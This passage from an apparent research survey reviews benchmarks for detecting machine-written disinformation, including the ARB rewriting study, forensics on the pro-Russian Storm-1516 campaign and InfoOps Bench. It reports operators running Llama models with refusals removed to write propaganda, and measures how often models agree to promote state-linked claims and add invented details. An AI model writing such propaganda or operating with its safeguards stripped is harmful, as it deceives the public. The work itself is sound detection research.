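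Above all, the dataset contains no deliberately false claims. The researchers told the model to keep to the facts, but nobody checked whether the original posts were true. The model's output was also only approximately factual, since the generated post about Mexico attributes the death toll to officials whom the original post never mentioned.

The design could test veracity if a researcher changed 319 deaths to 3,190 on the card and had the same model write a second post. The two posts would differ in truth and little else. A style-based detector would have to tell them apart if it had learned to spot falsehood in machine writing. It very likely couldn't, because the style of the sentence doesn't depend on the number. A claim-checking detector could, if somebody had published the death toll.

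### Rewriting with a control

*ARB* (Perrone and Romano, 2026) used matched versions to study rewriting in longer texts. It started with 1,800 human-written news articles, stories and web pages of 150 to 500 words. Each of four open models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, wrote a new text on the same topic, rewrote the human text, and rewrote its own text. The table gives the recall of the three detectors that worked at all, at a false positive rate of 1%.

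| Detector | Written by a model | Human text, rewritten by a model | Machine text, rewritten by the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 30.8% | 78.3% |
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 15.1% | 83.0% |
| RADAR | 66.8% | 12.2% | 64.6% |

The last column is the control. The detectors still caught most machine text after it was rewritten, so rewriting in general does not explain the sharp drop in the middle column. Something about rewritten human text makes it harder to detect.

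The explanation could be the human origin of the content or the amount of rewriting. The models changed human texts much more than their own, with an average edit distance of 0.60 compared with 0.35, where 0 means no change. Perrone and Romano acknowledge that their design can't separate the two explanations. Separating them would require rewrites that change both kinds of text equally.

Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars performed near chance on CrisisFake but caught more than 90% of the machine-written texts in ARB. Text length could explain the difference, but so could the CrisisFake generator's special training in writing realistic posts. A benchmark for social media therefore needs social media posts, even if longer texts are easier to collect.

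Whether 15% recall on rewritten human text is a failure depends on what the detector is used for. A detector should flag a propagandist's polished lie, but arguably not a journalist's polished draft. ARB can't distinguish these cases because it has no veracity labels. Its authorship labels also need a rule for mixed texts. Perrone and Romano cite a recommendation by Dycke and colleagues that dataset builders state the minimum share of machine-written words that makes a document count as AI-generated.

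The two benchmarks also set thresholds differently. ARB sets them on its own human texts, which a platform can't do with posts that have not arrived yet. CrisisFake sets them on posts about other disasters. With such a threshold, Fast-DetectGPT with Gemma caught 2.0% of machine-written posts and wrongly flagged 1.8% of human-written ones. It would have caught 6.0% if the researchers had used the test labels to fix its false positive rate at 5%.

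*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian texts, reports a more extreme case, in which a classifier had a perfect AUROC of 1.0 but a median false positive rate of 100% on human documents from an unseen source. It ranked machine-written texts above human ones, but at the fixed threshold it labelled everything machine-written.

### Matching a claim to its evidence

Loth generalises the problem in a doctoral thesis submitted in September 2026 (Loth, 2026, *Dissertation Submitted*). Loth argues that a high hit rate on a detector's own text collection doesn't show that the detector recognises machine authorship, because it may only be separating that collection from others. The calibrated classifier in CrisisFake is a good example. Loth uses this analysis to derive a sequence of checks for anyone who builds or evaluates a detection benchmark.

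The thesis also contains what Loth calls a measurability map. The map lists the kind of observation that would support each claim about a disinformation campaign, and distinguishes between direct evidence, substitute measures and what remains unobserved. This is useful for benchmark builders because truth, authorship and intent each need separate evidence.

Loth's own tools keep some of these claims apart. *Industrialized Deception* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) describes RogueGPT, which generates news texts for experiments and stores the prompt, model and settings with each one. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), 504 people rated such texts on separate scales for origin and truth. However, the newest of the seven generators in that study was GPT-4o, so careful records alone don't keep a collection up to date.

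### What a real campaign can supply

Researchers generated all the machine-written texts in these benchmarks with their own prompts, so they know a machine wrote them. Texts from real campaigns would be more realistic, but someone would have to establish afterwards who wrote them and why.

Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, attempted this for Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that spread stories through websites imitating news outlets. They collected 2,646 French articles from 84 sites that the French agency VIGINUM and security researchers at Insikt Group had identified in 2025. They found traces of instructions given to a language model on 50 of the sites.

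One article ended with a model-generated checklist of compliance with ten instructions. These included rewriting the source article in French, leaving out the names of other media, condemning President Macron and the Ukrainian leadership, and presenting Putin positively. The checklist is much better evidence than a detector's score because it shows both that a model wrote the text and what the operator wanted.

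Such evidence is scarce, however. The researchers found it in 238 articles, about 9% of the collection: 115 with comments by the model on its task, 81 in which it adopted a persona such as an expert with 30 years' experience, and 42 with stray English. The stray English is the weakest evidence, since one of the examples, "Subscribe to get the latest posts sent to your email", could easily come from blogging software. Another language model identified the traces, and nobody measured its error rate against human judgments.

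For the remaining 91%, the evidence of machine authorship comes from the two organisations' reports and from patterns across the collection. Nearly 10% of the articles share more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% of articles from the French press group SIPA Ouest-France. If the collection were split at random, many test articles would therefore overlap heavily with training articles.

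Pairing the campaign's articles with SIPA's would also recreate the problem with ISOT, because every propaganda article would come from one set of sites and every legitimate article from another. Quoted sentences make up 32% of the average SIPA article and 11% of the average campaign article, so a detector could do well by counting quotation marks. Icard and colleagues point out that authorship, intent and source all differ between the two collections. The articles that the operators fed into the model would make a better comparison, if anyone could find them. Each pair would then cover the same event, much like the human texts and rewrites in ARB, where this kind of rewriting lowered recall the most.

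Identifying which model generated the articles is even harder. Insikt Group attributed them to Llama 3 models that the operators ran themselves, including versions with their refusals removed. To test this, Icard and colleagues had seven models rewrite the articles, on the theory that a model changes machine-written text less than human text. All three suspected Llama models showed the expected difference, but so did two models from the Mistral family that nobody had suspected, and the effect was strongest for Mistral. The test took an average of 95.5 hours of GPU time per model and did not identify which one the operators had used.

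If Insikt Group is right, a campaign that ran until late 2025 used models from 2024. A benchmark built only from the newest models would not test detectors on text from this kind of operator, who chooses a model because it is unrestricted and runs on their own machines.

The collection has no veracity labels either. An article that rewrites a true report and adds a paragraph condemning Macron may contain no checkable falsehood. LIAR labels statements for truth but lacks the evidence of authorship and intent that this collection provides.

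### Monitoring state-linked outlets

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) draws its claims from a much larger source, a monitoring system that takes in about a million articles and posts a week from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. The system extracts claims, removes duplicates and rates how harmful each claim would be if it were false and many people believed it. Each week, the researchers ask 17 language models to write posts promoting a sample of 50 claims. The benchmark scores the models' willingness to help and doesn't test detectors, but its claims could be used to build a test for them.

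The system infers intent from the source. Qualifying sources are outlets that are openly state-run or that someone has traced to a state, and the accounts of officials and diplomats. A state link is reasonable evidence of an outlet's purpose but weaker evidence of the purpose of any single article, since state media also publish ordinary news. The system doesn't record whether a person or a machine wrote the item.

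The claims need not be false. Quelle and colleagues contrast the invented story that President Zelensky had bought Hitler's Eagle's Nest with the claim that Ukraine can't win, a prediction that nobody can yet call true or false. GPT-5-mini checks each claim with a web search, and the scores exclude claims it rates true. A fact-checker's label would therefore fit only some of these claims, although all of them serve a state's campaign.

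Each project covers only certain campaigns. InfoOps Bench excludes accounts with no verifiable link to one of the three states, which leaves out most domestic operations, commercial fraud and untraced covert accounts. Icard and colleagues could collect only pages that were still online while the sites were disappearing. Leaked instructions come from careless operators, and text without them may still be AI-generated. A benchmark made from known campaigns will therefore underrepresent campaigns that hid successfully. The table applies Loth's three categories to the evidence from fact-checkers and from these two projects.

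| Claim about a text | Direct evidence | Substitute | Unobserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is false | facts that contradict it | the publisher's reputation | falsehoods that nobody checked |
| A machine wrote it | a generation record or leaked prompt | a detector's score, repeated sentences | machine text that someone edited carefully |
| The sender meant to deceive | the operator's instructions | the outlet's link to a state | the motives of untraced accounts |

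Researchers could combine the advantages of both approaches by having known models write posts about claims from real campaigns, as InfoOps Bench already does. The dataset would then depend on which models they chose. From 50 claims and four prompts, Ministral 14B would produce about 181 posts that kept or strengthened the claim, and Claude Haiku 4.5 would produce about 18.

The posts would also need new veracity labels. The three Ministral models added invented details in 62% to 67% of their responses, so the original fact-check would not cover everything in those posts. GPT-5.6 Sol toned the claim down in 35% of its responses, and some of those posts may be accurate.

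### A specification

A benchmark for detectors of false machine-written text should meet seven requirements. None of them concerns intent, because the text alone rarely shows it. If there is evidence about the sender, the dataset should record it separately.

| Requirement | Premise it tests | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate labels for veracity and authorship | 1: the label marks the right property | a fact-check and a record of origin for every item |
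| All four classes | 3: human and machine falsehoods differ from truth in the same way | checking machine-written true items by hand |
| Named and dated generators | 3 and 4 | little for commissioned texts, but often impossible for campaign texts |
| Separate events for training, thresholds and testing | 2: the score predicts results on new items | collecting many more events |
| Surface-only baselines | 2 and 3 | a few minutes of computing |
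| Results for each class at a fixed threshold | 2 and 3 | several hundred items per class |
| A retest at each major model release | 4: results hold for later generators | new texts and labels every time |

Veracity labels take the most work. Full Fact publishes about 750 checks and related pieces a year, so checking 1,000 new claims would occupy an organisation of that size for well over a year. Reusing existing verdicts takes less work, but the models may have seen them in training. For machine-written fakes, Huang and colleagues used a format that can save some work. They had their models output the central claim of each article and, when rewriting a true report, a list of the changes. A checker then knows where to look first, though the list may be incomplete.

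The four classes keep authorship from predicting whether an item is true. *Cross-LLM Paraphrase Laundering* (2026) attributes much of the near-perfect accuracy on common fake news benchmarks to a link between machine style and the "fake" label. The machine-written true items are the hardest to get right. When Ali and colleagues had three native speakers review 1,008 Urdu paraphrases, 9% differed slightly from the originals, mostly because GPT-4o had added context. At that rate, 90 of every 1,000 supposedly true items would need to be rechecked and possibly corrected.

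When a benchmark keeps training and test events separate, the number of posts overstates how much evidence it provides. CrisisFake has 12,000 texts but only nine test disasters, and a fifth of the original posts are about one earthquake in California. How well its results carry over to the next disaster depends more on those nine events than on the number of texts. If outlets or accounts could reveal the label, the builder has to separate them between training and test data too.

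A surface-only baseline takes so little work that every benchmark should include one. The builder trains a classifier only on length, punctuation, links and similar features, and publishes its score next to the detectors' scores. If the baseline does nearly as well as the best detector, the builder should fix the dataset before using it to rank detectors.

Results for each class can show failures that an average hides. On the smallest Urdu dataset, a single four-class model was 68% accurate overall, but its F1 was 0.76 on human-written fakes and only 0.58 on machine-written ones. Showing that a detector has a low false positive rate also requires many real items. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of real items on average has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 300 of them, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So even a perfect result on 300 items only just supports a claim that the rate is below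 1%. PolitiFact++ has 132 machine-written real articles, and a perfect result on those would leave rates of up to about 2.2% plausible. Items about the same event are not independent, so in practice a benchmark needs even larger samples.

Detectors need to be retested because an authorship detector can work on several model releases in a row and then fail badly on the next, as the study of 23 model versions showed. At the prices in VEX-Bench, 1,000 new misleading articles would cost about $15 to write and $179 to check automatically. Human review and the true articles would each add much more to the cost.

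A retest with a new generator needs two sets of claims. One should stay the same, since otherwise a lower score could mean that the new claims were harder. The other should be new, because later models may have learned the verdicts on the old claims, and a detector could rely on them. LiveFact avoids this problem by using recent events, but its claims then change along with the generator, which makes the generator's effect hard to isolate.
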